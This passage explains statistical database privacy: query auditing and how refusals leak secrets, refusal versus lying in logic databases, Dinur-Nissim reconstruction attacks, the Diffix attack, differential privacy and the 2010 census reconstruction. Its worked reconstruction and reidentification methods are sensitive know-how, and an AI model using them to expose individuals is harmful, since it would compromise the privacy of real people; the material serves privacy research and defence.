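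Changes to the data also complicate auditing. An arrival, like a departure between two payrolls, can expose one person's value, so the auditor needs a new column for each newcomer. It must also keep the columns of people who leave, as Shieh and Lin showed. Suppose the user has the total for Ann and Ben, and Ann leaves. If her column is deleted, the stored row has a single 1, under Ben, and the auditor wrongly marks his salary as known to the user. Deleting the column can also cause the opposite and worse mistake of missing a real disclosure. Suppose the user has the total for all three employees, 180. Without Ann's column, that row looks like a query about Ben and Cleo. If the user now asks for the total for Ben and Cleo, the auditor treats the question as a repeat and answers 130, which reveals that Ann earned 50.

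If the auditor keeps every column, the matrix grows without limit while the database stays the same size. Shieh and Lin propose keeping the columns of people who have left until everyone linked to them through a chain of shared queries has also left. The auditor can then delete the whole set safely. In a database where most queries cover large groups, nearly everyone is linked to someone who is still there, so this may free little space.

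The matrix also leaves out whatever the user learned elsewhere. Ann knows her own salary, so she can work out Ben's from the total for the two of them. An auditor can allow for this by starting her history with her own unit vector, and Adam and Wortmann note that an administrator can enter such knowledge. But the administrator has to know about it, and may not know that a colleague has told Ann what Cleo earns. Since Audit Expert allows queries about very small groups, one such fact can expose someone else's salary. The auditor can also be too strict, because it assumes that users know exactly who is in each group, which Adam and Wortmann thought was rarely true in practice.

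Finally, early questions limit what users may ask later. If someone begins with the total for Ann, Ben and Cleo, the auditor must refuse every other question about their salaries. The total for any two would reveal the third person's salary by subtraction, and the total for one person is that person's salary. Someone who begins with a pair can get two answers. In general, n independent sums would disclose all n salaries, so a user can get at most n − 1. After that, the auditor answers only questions whose answers the user can already work out from earlier ones.

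On a large database, an auditor may answer many queries before it reaches this limit. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor of sums refuses few queries when there are many records. But their auditor prevented only exact disclosure, and one that also had to prevent close estimates would reach its limit sooner.

The auditor also can't predict which questions will matter most. Even with the full list in advance, it would have no known fast way to choose the best ones to answer, because Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that maximizing the harmless information released is NP-complete. Keeping a separate history for each user lets newcomers start afresh, but users can get around the check by sharing answers. If everyone shares one history, the first users' questions determine what later users can learn, and one person could use up the whole allowance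 of safe answers on questions that interest nobody else.

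## Can a refusal give the secret away?

A database holds three confidential numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the system answers 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the system refuses. The user can conclude that each number is 5. Shmatikov uses this example, which comes from Kobbi Nissim, to teach a problem that *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) identified in earlier work on query auditing.

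The deduction relies on the auditor's rule, which is to give the true answer unless it would determine someone's value. Three numbers that add up to 15 have an average of 5, so the largest must be at least 5. Suppose it is 6. The numbers could then be 6, 5 and 4 in any order, so the answer would not determine any of them and the auditor would give it. The same is true of every maximum above 5, because any of the three numbers could be the largest. But if the maximum is 5, all three numbers must be 5, or the sum would fall short of 15. The auditor refuses only in this case, so a user who is refused learns all three values, just as they would have from the answer.

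A refusal can also reveal a secret when combined with a later answer. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each have a score between 0 and 100, and the auditor has to stop users from narrowing any score to a range one point wide. A user asks for the total of Ann's and Ben's scores, and the auditor refuses. The user can infer that both scores are within a point of 0 or both are within a point of 100, because any other total would leave a wider range for each score. The user then asks for Ben's and Cleo's total and gets 50. Ben's score can't be near 100, so he and Ann scored between 0 and 1, and Cleo scored between 49 and 50. The auditor gave the second total because it checked only earlier answers and ignored the refusal.

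Kenthapadi's Stanford thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that attackers could use some of the earlier auditors to compromise a large fraction of the people in a database. For example, suppose a user lists 100 patients in a fixed order and asks how many patients in each adjacent pair have a certain diagnosis. The auditor refuses if the answer is 0 or 2, because that would reveal both patients' status, but answers if it is 1, because that doesn't reveal which of them has the diagnosis. Either way, the user learns whether the two patients have the same status. After 99 queries, the user can sort all 100 patients into two groups, one with the diagnosis and one without, and needs to know only one patient's status to identify which group has it.

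### Refusals that users can predict

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed that an auditor should decide whether to refuse a query without looking at the data. An auditor is simulatable if a program that never sees the database, called the simulator, can make the same decisions using only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query. Users could run the simulator and predict every refusal, so a refusal gives them no new information. The matrix test for sums of unlimited values already has this property. *Denials leak information* is the 2013 journal version of their paper.

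Answers still reveal information, and a simulatable auditor can't check whether the true answer is harmful. So it must refuse if any answer consistent with the earlier queries and answers would disclose a value.

Suppose the three numbers are 1, 2 and 12. A maximum of 12 would not reveal which number is which. But the earlier sum of 15 fits both this database and the one with three 5s, so the auditor must treat them alike. If it gave the maximum in the first case, it would also have to give it in the second, where the answer reveals all three numbers, so it must refuse in both. The same applies to any other sum s, since all three numbers could be s/3. Once a user has the sum for a group, the auditor cannot release the maximum for that group, whatever the data are. Honest users therefore lose an answer that is nearly always harmless because of a case that may never occur.

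The loss is much greater for yes/no data. If a user asks how many of 1,000 patients have a diagnosis, the answer could be 1,000, which would reveal everyone's status. Shmatikov notes that every such count has the same problem, and suggests that the auditor should consider the actual values. A simulatable auditor isn't allowed to look at them, so if it has to prevent every exact disclosure, it must refuse even the first count.

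Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that a simulatable auditor can handle queries for a maximum if it only has to prevent exact disclosure. There are infinitely many possible answers, but the auditor only needs to consider whether an answer is above, below or equal to each earlier one. With 20 different earlier answers, it has at most 41 cases to test.

For example, suppose a user has learned that the higher of Ann's and Ben's salaries is $60,000. If the user asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cleo, the auditor must refuse, because any figure above $60,000 would have to be Cleo's. If the group also includes Dan, the auditor can answer, because a higher figure could be Cleo's or Dan's.

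An auditor might instead refuse some harmless queries at random, which makes a refusal weaker evidence that a query was dangerous but doesn't eliminate that evidence. Suppose the auditor refuses every dangerous query and refuses each harmless one with probability p. By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds that the query was dangerous by 1/p. If the user initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that the query was dangerous and p is 0.1, one refusal raises that chance to about 9 percent. If the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time, the user can learn more by repeating the query, and three refusals in a row raise the chance to 91 percent.

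The auditor could store its choice and repeat it, but it would have to recognise the same query when it is reworded, the same difficulty Denning encountered with random samples. Even one refusal leaks some information unless p is 1, in which case the auditor refuses harmless and dangerous queries alike.

### Disclosure as a change in probability

A ban on exact disclosure is too strict for the 1,000 patients, since it forbids the count because of an answer that will almost never occur. It is also too lenient, because it allows very close estimates. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore proposed a second definition of disclosure, which compares what a user could believe before and after seeing the answers.

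The auditor starts with a probability distribution for the data and divides the range of possible values into intervals. For each person and each interval, the probability that the person's value lies in that interval must stay close to its starting value. With a tolerance of λ, the new probability divided by the old one must stay between 1 − λ and 1/(1 − λ). If there was a 10 percent chance that Ann earned between $50,000 and $60,000 and λ is 0.2, the answers together must not move that chance below 8 percent or above 12.5 percent.

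The auditor guarantees that an attacker's chance of causing a breach within a set number of queries stays below a small limit. When a new query arrives, the auditor generates many random databases that fit the earlier answers, computes the new answer for each, and refuses if too many of those answers would cause a breach. It never uses the true answer to decide, so its refusals still reveal nothing. Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that this works for sums if the data come from a log-concave distribution, such as the uniform distribution or the bell curve.

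Under such a definition, an extremely unlikely answer, such as all 1,000 patients having the diagnosis, no longer forces a refusal. If each patient independently has a 30 percent chance of the diagnosis, the chance that they all have it is less than 1 in 10^500. The maximum of 1, 2 and 12 still looks dangerous, but for a better reason than before, because a user who knows that the sum is 15 and the maximum is 12 gives each number a one-in-three chance of being exactly 12.

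The definition's weak point is its assumption that attackers start with the same probability distribution as the auditor, but a colleague who already knows some of the salaries doesn't. The definition can also treat ordinary research as a breach. If a count shows that a disease is twice as common as the auditor assumed, it doubles the estimated probability that each patient in the database has the disease.

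### Refusing and lying in logic databases

Researchers working on logic databases, which store statements instead of figures, dealt separately with refusals that reveal secrets. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues, 2015) traces this work to *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, 1983). In controlled query evaluation, an administrator lists the secrets, and a program called a censor checks each query against that list and a log of earlier answers. If the true answer would give a secret away, the system either refuses or lies.

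Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* gives the example of an employer who queries a database of job applicants. The database's censor must hide the fact that an applicant has cancer, but it may disclose that an applicant doesn't. If it refused only when the applicant had cancer, an employer who knew the rule would learn the diagnosis from the refusal. The censor therefore also refuses when the applicant doesn't have cancer. When every question has a yes or no answer, it refuses if either answer would reveal a secret. Its decision depends on the log, the list and the query but not on the data, so it is effectively a simulatable auditor, though it isn't called one. Officials who refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists rely on the same principle.

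A lying system could say that no applicant has cancer. Employers who knew the rule would learn nothing from this, just as they learn nothing from a uniform refusal, but other employers would believe it. Biskup and Weibert point out that a system that only refuses never gives a false answer, which matters in a hospital where staff use the database to choose medication. But users notice a refusal at once and can start working out the reason.

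Lies also have to fit what the user already knows. Suppose an employer knows that an applicant has either cancer or AIDS, and the system must keep both diagnoses secret. A system that refuses can decline both questions, and the employer learns nothing new. If a lying system denies that the applicant has cancer, the employer will conclude that the applicant has AIDS, and if it denies both, the employer will know that it lied. A lying system must therefore also hide the fact that at least one of the secrets is true, and it cannot safely answer someone who already knows that.

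Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, compared refusal with lying for users who don't know what is on the list of secrets. In this field, a secrecy is a statement whose truth and falsity are both protected, such as a statement of an applicant's sex. Biskup found that refusal could protect the same secrets as lying and still give more useful answers. Users who don't know the list can't easily tell what prompted a refusal, so the censor needs fewer extra refusals as cover. But people can often guess what is on such a list. For example, most would expect a hospital to protect diagnoses.

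The choice changes again when a database lacks some information and can truthfully answer "don't know". Biskup and Weibert's censor for such databases refuses to answer the employer's question if the applicant has cancer or if the database doesn't know, but it answers if the applicant is healthy. They count this as safe because a database with no information about cancer would have produced the same refusal. They also proved that no safe censor of this type can use fewer kinds of extra refusal.

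But their definition only requires that the user can't be certain. If the database records cancer for two applicants in a hundred and has no information on two others, a refusal raises the probability that an applicant has a recorded cancer from 2 percent to 50 percent. An employer might well reject the applicant on those odds.

In *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Weibert describe a method that combines lying and refusal. If the applicant has cancer, the system falsely says "don't know". It refuses only when "yes", "no" and "don't know" would each give something away. This avoids the trouble with cancer and AIDS, because the system can still refuse when no answer is safe. On the cancer question, though, the lie gives more protection than a refusal only against people who don't know how the system works. An employer who does know learns the same thing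 from either response, that the applicant has cancer or the information is missing.

Sometimes the secret is that an answer exists at all. Biskup and Weibert give the example of Jim, who is supposed to be doing housework but sneaks off to watch his football team. His wife must not learn that he knows the result. If he declines to discuss the score only when he has been to the match, she can infer from his refusal that he went.

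Another approach is to decide in advance what users may see. Cuenca Grau and colleagues describe censors that answer every query truthfully from a restricted view of the data, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. But if two facts are harmless separately and reveal a secret together, the designer has to choose which one to leave out. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids an arbitrary choice by giving only the answers that every optimal censor would give, but users then can't get either fact.

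### Keeping account of refusals

Simulatable auditing is stricter than necessary if the only aim is to hide exact values. In the example of the three numbers, the auditor could refuse whenever the maximum is 6 or less and answer otherwise. Users who knew this rule would learn from a refusal that all three numbers were between 3 and 6, but not what any of them was. If the numbers were 1, 2 and 12, the auditor would answer. Although this rule depends on the data, it hides the one dangerous case among many harmless ones, much as Biskup and Weibert's censor hides cancer among missing records.

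An auditor of this kind has to keep track of what its refusals reveal. In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014) propose working out everything users can learn from each refusal, then checking new queries against both that information and the earlier answers. Their method covers sums, maximums, minimums and deviations, and treats the audit as a series of convex optimization problems, which computers can usually solve efficiently. In the example of the three scores, such an auditor would record that Ann's and Ben's scores were both near 0 or both near 100, and so would withhold Ben's and Cleo's total of 50.

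Keeping this record doesn't help if the refusal has already revealed the secret. When the three numbers are all 5 and the auditor refuses only in that case, neither answering nor refusing is safe. The auditor needs a rule from the start that makes it refuse in some harmless cases too.

Calculating what a refusal reveals also requires knowing what the user already knows. Suppose the auditor refuses whenever the maximum is 6 or less, and a user has found out elsewhere that one of the three numbers is 3. The other two add up to 12, so if the auditor refuses, the user can conclude that both are 6. A simulatable auditor would have refused whatever the numbers were, so its refusal would have told that user nothing.

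## How many accurate answers does it take to rebuild a database?

Query auditing keeps answers exact but has to refuse questions as the query history grows. A database owner can avoid most refusals by adding a random error to every answer. The errors must be large enough to prevent reconstruction, the rebuilding of individual records from published statistics. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out roughly how large the errors must be.

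### Rebuilding seven records by hand

Reconstruction is easiest to follow with exact figures. Suppose a statistical agency surveys the seven adults on a block and publishes the table below. It withholds any row that covers fewer than three people, such as the one for disabled men.

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4 | 37 | 40 |
| Men | 3 | 29 | 45 |
| Disabled residents | 4 | 53 | 52 |
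| Disabled women | 3 | 40 | 42 |

Four residents are disabled and three of them are women, so the fourth is a man. The ages of all four add up to 4 × 52 = 208 and those of the three disabled women to 3 × 42 = 126, so he is 82. The ages of all four women add up to 4 × 40 = 160, so the woman who is not disabled is 160 − 126 = 34. The three men's ages add up to 135, which leaves 53 for the other two men. The men's median age is 29, so one of these two is 29 and the other is 24.

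That leaves the three disabled women. One is 40, and the ages of the other two add up to 86. The median for all four disabled residents is 53, halfway between the second and third ages. Those are 40 and the age of the oldest woman, so she is 66 and the youngest is 20. The table therefore reveals the age, sex and disability status of all seven residents. It contains no names, but a neighbour who knows the 82-year-old man can learn from it that he is disabled.

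With larger tables, an attacker writes each figure as a constraint and has a program search for databases that satisfy all of them. If only one database fits, it must be the real one. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that a large number of databases may fit the same statistics, but an attacker can still learn any records that all of those databases share. If the agency had also withheld the median age of disabled residents, 17 databases would fit the table, but five of the seven records would be the same in all of them. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues) describes an attack that ranks rebuilt records by how likely they are to appear in the real data.

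### Asking about every subset

Noise spoils this kind of exact deduction, because the noisy figures may not fit any database. Dinur and Nissim asked whether an attacker could still get most of the records right. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain diagnosis (1 for yes, 0 for no). In each query, the attacker names a subset of the people and asks how many of them have a 1. The system may return any number within E of the true count. The attacker knows who is in each subset but none of the bits.

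In their first theorem, an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power asks about every possible subset, then picks any list of n bits that agrees with all the answers to within E. Such a list always exists, since the true one qualifies. The chosen list is wrong about at most 4E people.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 patients and E is 50. If a candidate list gives a 0 to more than 100 patients who have the diagnosis, one of the attacker's queries covered exactly those patients, because the attacker asked about every possible group. The true count for that query is more than 100, but the candidate implies a count of 0. No answer can be within 50 of both, so the answer the attacker received rules the candidate out. The same argument applies to patients who wrongly get a 1. Any remaining candidate therefore has at most 100 errors of each kind, so at least 800 of its 1,000 bits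 are right.

Getting 80 percent right isn't impressive if only 5 percent of the patients have the diagnosis, because guessing that nobody has it is right 95 percent of the time. But the attacker makes fewer mistakes as the error in the answers shrinks. If E is 5, the attacker gets at least 980 bits right, whatever the bits are. Preventing the attack requires errors that are a sizeable fraction of n, which makes most of the answers useless.

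The attack is impractical because 1,000 patients have 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020), which looks at the theorems from the viewpoint of official statistics, gives this one little practical relevance. But Dwork, Smith and colleagues point out in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that the theorem rules out publishing a noisy table that accurately answers every question someone might later think of, even if people will only ever ask a few, so the publisher has to choose which questions matter.

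### Asking random questions

The second theorem is more worrying because it shows that if E is well below √n, an attacker can recover almost all the bits in polynomial time with about n log² n randomly chosen queries. For 1,000 patients, that is tens of thousands of queries, ignoring constant factors. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, put the requirement lower still, at a number proportional to n.

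The square root arises because mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about m people. A random subset contains about half of them. Some of these mistakes raise the candidate's count and others lower it, but they rarely cancel completely, and the remaining difference is typically at least √m/2. A candidate survives only if its count is within 2E of the true count on every query. If √m/2 is well above 2E, each random query has a good chance of ruling the candidate out. The survivors are therefore wrong about at most some multiple of E² people, which is a small share of n when E is well below √n.

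This also explains why so few queries are enough. There are 2^n candidate databases, but if each query eliminates a fixed fraction of the remaining bad ones, a number of queries proportional to n eliminates them all.

Searching through 2^n candidates would still take too long, so the attacker lets each bit be any number between 0 and 1. A linear program can then find numbers that agree with all the answers, and the attacker rounds each one to 0 or 1. The full proof is harder than the sketch above because it must also rule out bad fractional solutions.

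In a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so counts with errors of about 10 would be open to this attack. Most statisticians would consider such errors small. They are smaller than the chance variation expected from surveying a different 10,000 people.

Since the queries are random, the attacker doesn't have to design them around a target, which a tracker attack requires. The European paper notes that the theorem can therefore also apply to a fixed set of published tables. It also draws the more reassuring conclusion that an agency can settle on a fixed amount of noise if it fixes the number of figures it will publish. The danger also depends heavily on the type of figure. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an attacker can use counts of people who share several characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday. Histograms, which count each person in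 only one group, can be published with much smaller errors without this danger.

Giving occasional wildly wrong answers does little to protect the database. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) describes a later version of the attack that still works when almost 24 percent of the answers are arbitrarily wrong.

### An attack on a commercial system

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018), Cohen and Nissim tried the method on Diffix, a commercial product that let analysts ask unlimited counting queries and added a small random error to each answer. Its maker, Aircloak, had invited researchers to attack it and offered prizes of up to $5,000.

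The designers of Diffix had anticipated the averaging attack that worried Denning in 1980. They restricted mathematical operators so that users couldn't easily reword a query, banned the word "or", and added more noise for each extra condition. Describing a random subset of people ordinarily takes many conditions, so the noise would have been too great. Cohen and Nissim got around this by using the clients' identification numbers. Each query multiplied each client's number by a prime, raised the result to a power, and selected the clients for whom a particular digit had a certain property. The subset was random enough for the attack and took only one condition to describe.

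The attack targeted a table of real loans from a Czech bank. It used 3,500 queries about 73 clients to find out which of them had a particular loan status. The errors in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, about half the square root of 73. The linear program got all 73 clients right, and it did equally well on groups of 110, 130 and 142.

Cohen and Nissim then simulated the system to find out how many queries they had needed. For 100 people and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95 percent at 1,150 queries and 99 percent at 2,050. With 2,550 queries, average accuracy fell below 95 percent once the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. The attack on the real system required knowing the identification numbers beforehand, but in another simulation the same method found 11 of the 12 numbers in use within a range of about 100 and did not wrongly identify any unused numbers.

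Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness, but Cohen and Nissim had not examined the new restrictions when they wrote. A far larger test, on the 2010 US census, led the Census Bureau to adopt differential privacy for its 2020 data, years before the Department of Commerce banned the use of statistical noise.

### What differential privacy promises

Preventing reconstruction is a low standard for privacy. Suppose the owner of a database draws a random half of the records once and answers every question from that half, doubling the counts. The answers could reveal every bit in the sample, completely exposing the people in it, yet an attacker who guessed the remaining bits would still get only about three-quarters of the database right.

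Differential privacy is a stricter requirement that protects each person. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, compare any two databases x and x′ that differ by one person's record. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

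Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in S].

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10.5 percent. At ε = 0, the output can't depend on the data.

An exact count fails this test for every ε, because if one person leaves the group, the probability of getting the old count drops from 1 to 0. Publishing a random half of the records also fails, because a person's record can't appear if that person isn't in the database. Randomness alone is therefore not enough, and having a language model word its replies differently each time doesn't guarantee passing the test.

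For a count, it is enough to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of an error y is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|).

Removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, so the whole curve shifts by at most 1. Its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the most the definition allows. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1.

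The noise is the same size whether the count is 20 or two million, so it would make a count of 20 useless but hardly affect the larger one. Sums need more noise, in proportion to the most one person can contribute. If the firm of 100 employees capped each salary at $200,000 in the calculation and published its $6 million payroll at ε = 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about $2.8 million.

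*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that sees the number of employees receiving prenatal care rise on the day someone joins. If each day's count carries its own noise at ε = 0.1, the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of 20, which hides a change of one.

### The privacy budget

A user can still ask for the same count many times and average the answers. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, but it tracks the privacy loss, which adds up across answers under basic composition. If the system adds fresh noise each time, the probability of a set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε multiply and their exponents add.

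Suppose a user asks for the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1. Each answer has noise with a standard deviation of about 14, but averaging all 100 reduces it to about 1.4. The total privacy loss is 100 × 0.1 = 10. The user gained nothing by repeating the question, because a single answer at ε = 10 would have had the same privacy loss and a standard deviation of only 0.14.

The owner can therefore set a privacy budget, the total privacy loss allowed across all answers from one dataset, and stop when the next answer would exceed it. If the budget is 1, the system gives ten such answers and refuses the eleventh. This refusal reveals nothing about the data because, like a simulatable auditor's refusals, it depends only on what users already know.

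Basic composition assumes the worst about every answer. For a repeated count, the loss reaches its maximum only if all the random errors fall on the far side of the true values, and with 100 answers the chance of that is 1 in 2^100. Advanced composition gives a smaller total by allowing for a tiny probability δ (delta) on top of the usual bound:

Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in S] + δ.

For k answers that each have a loss of ε₀, Steinke's version of the theorem gives a total of

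ε = kε₀²/2 + ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)).

With 100 answers at 0.1 each and δ set to one in a million, this comes to 0.5 + 5.26, or about 5.8 instead of 10. But for fewer than about 30 such answers, simple addition gives a lower total than advanced composition.

The difference between basic and advanced composition grows with the number of answers. Suppose an owner wants to release 100 counts with a total loss of 1. Each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 141 under basic composition and about 76 under advanced composition. For 10,000 counts, the noise grows a hundredfold to about 14,100 under basic composition, but only tenfold to about 760 under advanced composition. If the number of counts is proportional to n, advanced composition requires noise proportional to √n, which is the level at which Dinur and Nissim's fast attack stops working. So in this case an owner can't add much less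 noise than differential privacy requires without risking reconstruction.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee doesn't depend on what an attacker knows, so it holds even against someone who has every other record. Unlike an auditor, the system doesn't need to track what each user already knows. Once the system has released an answer, nobody can increase the privacy loss by doing calculations on it, however much computing power they have.

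When users draw on the same privacy budget, pooling their answers can't push the total loss above that budget. But the first users can exhaust it, as they can a shared query history. With separate budgets, the losses add up across everyone who pools their answers. If two hospitals with some of the same patients each publish statistics at ε = 1, the loss for a shared patient is at most 2, even if neither hospital knows about the other.

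The guarantee does not hide facts about groups, which are what research is meant to discover. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that Alice smokes. If a differentially private study shows that smoking is strongly linked to lung disease, the attacker will conclude that Alice is at high risk. That could harm her, but the attacker would have reached the same conclusion if she had stayed out of the study.

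People whose data are linked get less protection. The bound applies to one record, and for a group of k people it weakens to kε. If five members of a household all catch the same infection, a count released at ε = 1 protects the fact of the household's infection with a bound of only ε = 5. The limit on the change in probability rises from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 148. A secret that shows up in hundreds of records, such as the presence of a military unit in a town, may get no useful protection.

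The definition also doesn't specify how large ε should be. Suppose an employer knows everything in a health database except whether Ann has diabetes, and thinks the chance is 50 percent. One count at ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 52.5 percent, while a total loss of 10 allows a rise to 99.995 percent. This is only an upper limit, and the employer who averaged 100 counts would still be unsure about Ann, because the typical error of 1.4 is larger than the difference she makes to the count. But the guarantee no longer rules out near certainty, and other sets of queries might come closer to the limit.

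The owner can't just choose a tiny ε either. Changing one record at a time can turn any database of n people into any other of the same size, so if ε is far below 1/n, all databases of that size produce nearly the same outputs and no statistic is useful. Dwork and colleagues treat the choice of ε between these extremes as a matter of policy.

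## Could the 2010 United States census be rebuilt from its published tables?

Much of the census could be rebuilt. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) used only published tables to rebuild a record for every resident on 70 percent of the country's inhabited census blocks. Several members of the team worked for the Census Bureau, and Abowd had been its chief scientist. Their longer technical report (2023) describes the method in detail.

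A rebuilt record carries no name, however, and critics have argued since 2021 over whether the experiment exposed anyone.

### Different rules for tables and records

The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them in 180 sets of tables. Many of these tables describe single blocks, the smallest areas in census geography. About 6.2 million blocks had residents in 2010, with populations ranging from one person to more than a thousand.

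Before making the tables, the bureau swapped the locations of some households, pairing those with the same number of people and the same number of adults, usually in neighbouring areas. It could pick almost any household but favoured those on sparsely populated blocks and those with a member whose race was unique on the block. It kept the exact swapping rate secret.

All the published data came from this swapped file, but the bureau had much stricter rules for individual records than for tables. It released records for only a 10 percent sample of the population, and it identified no area in them with fewer than 100,000 people and no category with fewer than 10,000 people nationwide. The tables covered everyone and had no such minimums, so they could describe a block with a single resident. Because of the swapping, the bureau told users not to treat a count of one or two as information about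 a specific person.

This difference makes sense only if nobody can turn the tables back into records. Abowd and colleagues argue that if someone can, the bureau should have applied its rules for records to the tables, which would have meant withholding most of the figures for blocks.

### Turning tables back into records

The experiment covered each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, which in the census means Hispanic or not. It used 34 of the 180 table sets. Of these, 18 gave figures for blocks and 16 for tracts, which contain an average of about 86 inhabited blocks each.

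Some of the reconstruction takes no computation. Two of the block tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups. The groups are single years up to 21, then ranges of two to five years, then 85 and over. If the tables show one woman aged 30 to 34 on a block, an attacker can write down a record for her that lacks only her race and ethnicity.

To fill in the rest, a program creates yes/no variables for possible records. Suppose a block has 50 women aged 22 to 24. At most 50 of them can be 22-year-old Hispanic Asian women, so the program creates 50 variables for that description, and does the same for every other description. Each published figure becomes an equation. For example, the variables for Asian residents must add up to the published number of Asian residents. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then searches for any set of values that satisfies all the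 equations.

Whole-number problems like these can be intractable in the worst case, as researchers found when they tried to audit yes/no data, but Gurobi solved these ones quickly. Many counts for a small block are zero, and each zero rules out a large number of possible records.

### How an attacker knows that a block has one solution

A reconstruction may fit the tables and still be wrong, because others may fit them too. Suppose four people live on a block: a White man, a Black woman and two boys, aged 6 and 8. The block tables give race by age group, and they show one White boy and one Black boy aged 5 to 9. Two reconstructions fit, since the 6-year-old could be White or Black. But the tract tables give race by single year of age. If they show no 6-year-old Black boys in the tract, the 6-year-old must be White, and only one reconstruction fits.

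Abowd and colleagues automated this check. Once they had one reconstruction of a block, a second program searched for the reconstruction that differed most from it while still fitting the tables. They call this difference solution variability, and it is the largest share of the rebuilt records that could be wrong. For the family of four, it is 50 percent without the tract tables, because the boys' two records could change. Adding the tract tables reduces it to zero. When it is zero, no other reconstruction fits the tables, so the rebuilt records must be identical to those in the bureau's swapped file. An attacker can establish this without seeing any confidential data.

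The exact version of this search was too slow to run for the whole country because it has to consider all the blocks in a tract together. The researchers therefore took one block at a time and treated the tract figures as upper limits instead of exact totals. Loosening the constraints can add possible reconstructions but can't remove any, so a block with only one solution under the looser constraints also has only one under the exact constraints.

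With the 38 age groups, solution variability was zero on 70 percent of inhabited blocks. These blocks had 97 million residents, less than a third of the population, because they averaged about 22 residents each, compared with more than 110 on the remaining blocks.

*Generate-then-Verify* (2025) shows that on other blocks too, as in the survey of seven residents, an attacker can be certain of some records.

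But this certainty applies only to the swapped file. As *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out, the experiment tried to recover the data after swapping, not people's original answers. If the bureau had swapped the family of four with one from another block, the attacker would have matched the swapped file perfectly but placed the wrong family on the block.

### From records to names

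To reidentify people, an attacker needs a list of names with addresses, sexes and ages. The attacker links each person to a rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age, and reads their race and ethnicity from that record. Abowd and colleagues counted a link as correct only if the person's original census answers agreed with it.

This step has its own errors, so the accuracy of a reconstruction doesn't determine how many people an attacker can reidentify. Even on a perfectly rebuilt block, the list may have someone's address wrong, or swapping may have put a stranger's record where theirs should be.

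The researchers tried two lists. The first combined commercial databases from around 2010, but only 37 percent of its usable entries agreed with a census record on person, block, sex and age group. For the second, they took the same details from the census itself to simulate an attacker with excellent information.

The most important results concern certain people on blocks with one solution. They are easy to find because nobody else on the block has the same sex and age group, and their race or ethnicity is hard to guess because it differs from the most common combination on the block.

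| Attacker's list | People in the group | Linked to a record | Race and ethnicity correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census-quality | 3.4 million | 2.418 million | 2.301 million |
| Commercial | 908,000 | 587,000 | 560,000 |

The attacker with the census-quality list linked 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people in this group and was right about 95 percent of those, or 68 percent of the whole group. The paper's abstract reports the 95 percent accuracy as if it covered all 3.4 million. Swapping probably protected most of the people who could not be linked. On these blocks the rebuilt sexes and age groups match the swapped file exactly, so if someone could not be linked, the file no longer had a matching person on the block.

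The commercial list did equally well among the people it linked, at 95.4 percent, but this overstates its value to an attacker because the researchers included only people whom the list placed on the correct block. An attacker wouldn't know which entries those were. In an earlier analysis that used the whole commercial list, the bureau linked 45 percent of the population and confirmed only 38 percent of those links.

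### Could the matches be luck?

The bureau first described the experiment in detail in 2021, in court papers for a lawsuit Alabama had brought. Its claims were much broader then. It reported that 46.48 percent of the rebuilt records matched someone on the block in age, sex, race and ethnicity. It also said an attacker with census-quality data could reidentify as many as 179 million people, or 58 percent of the population. Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

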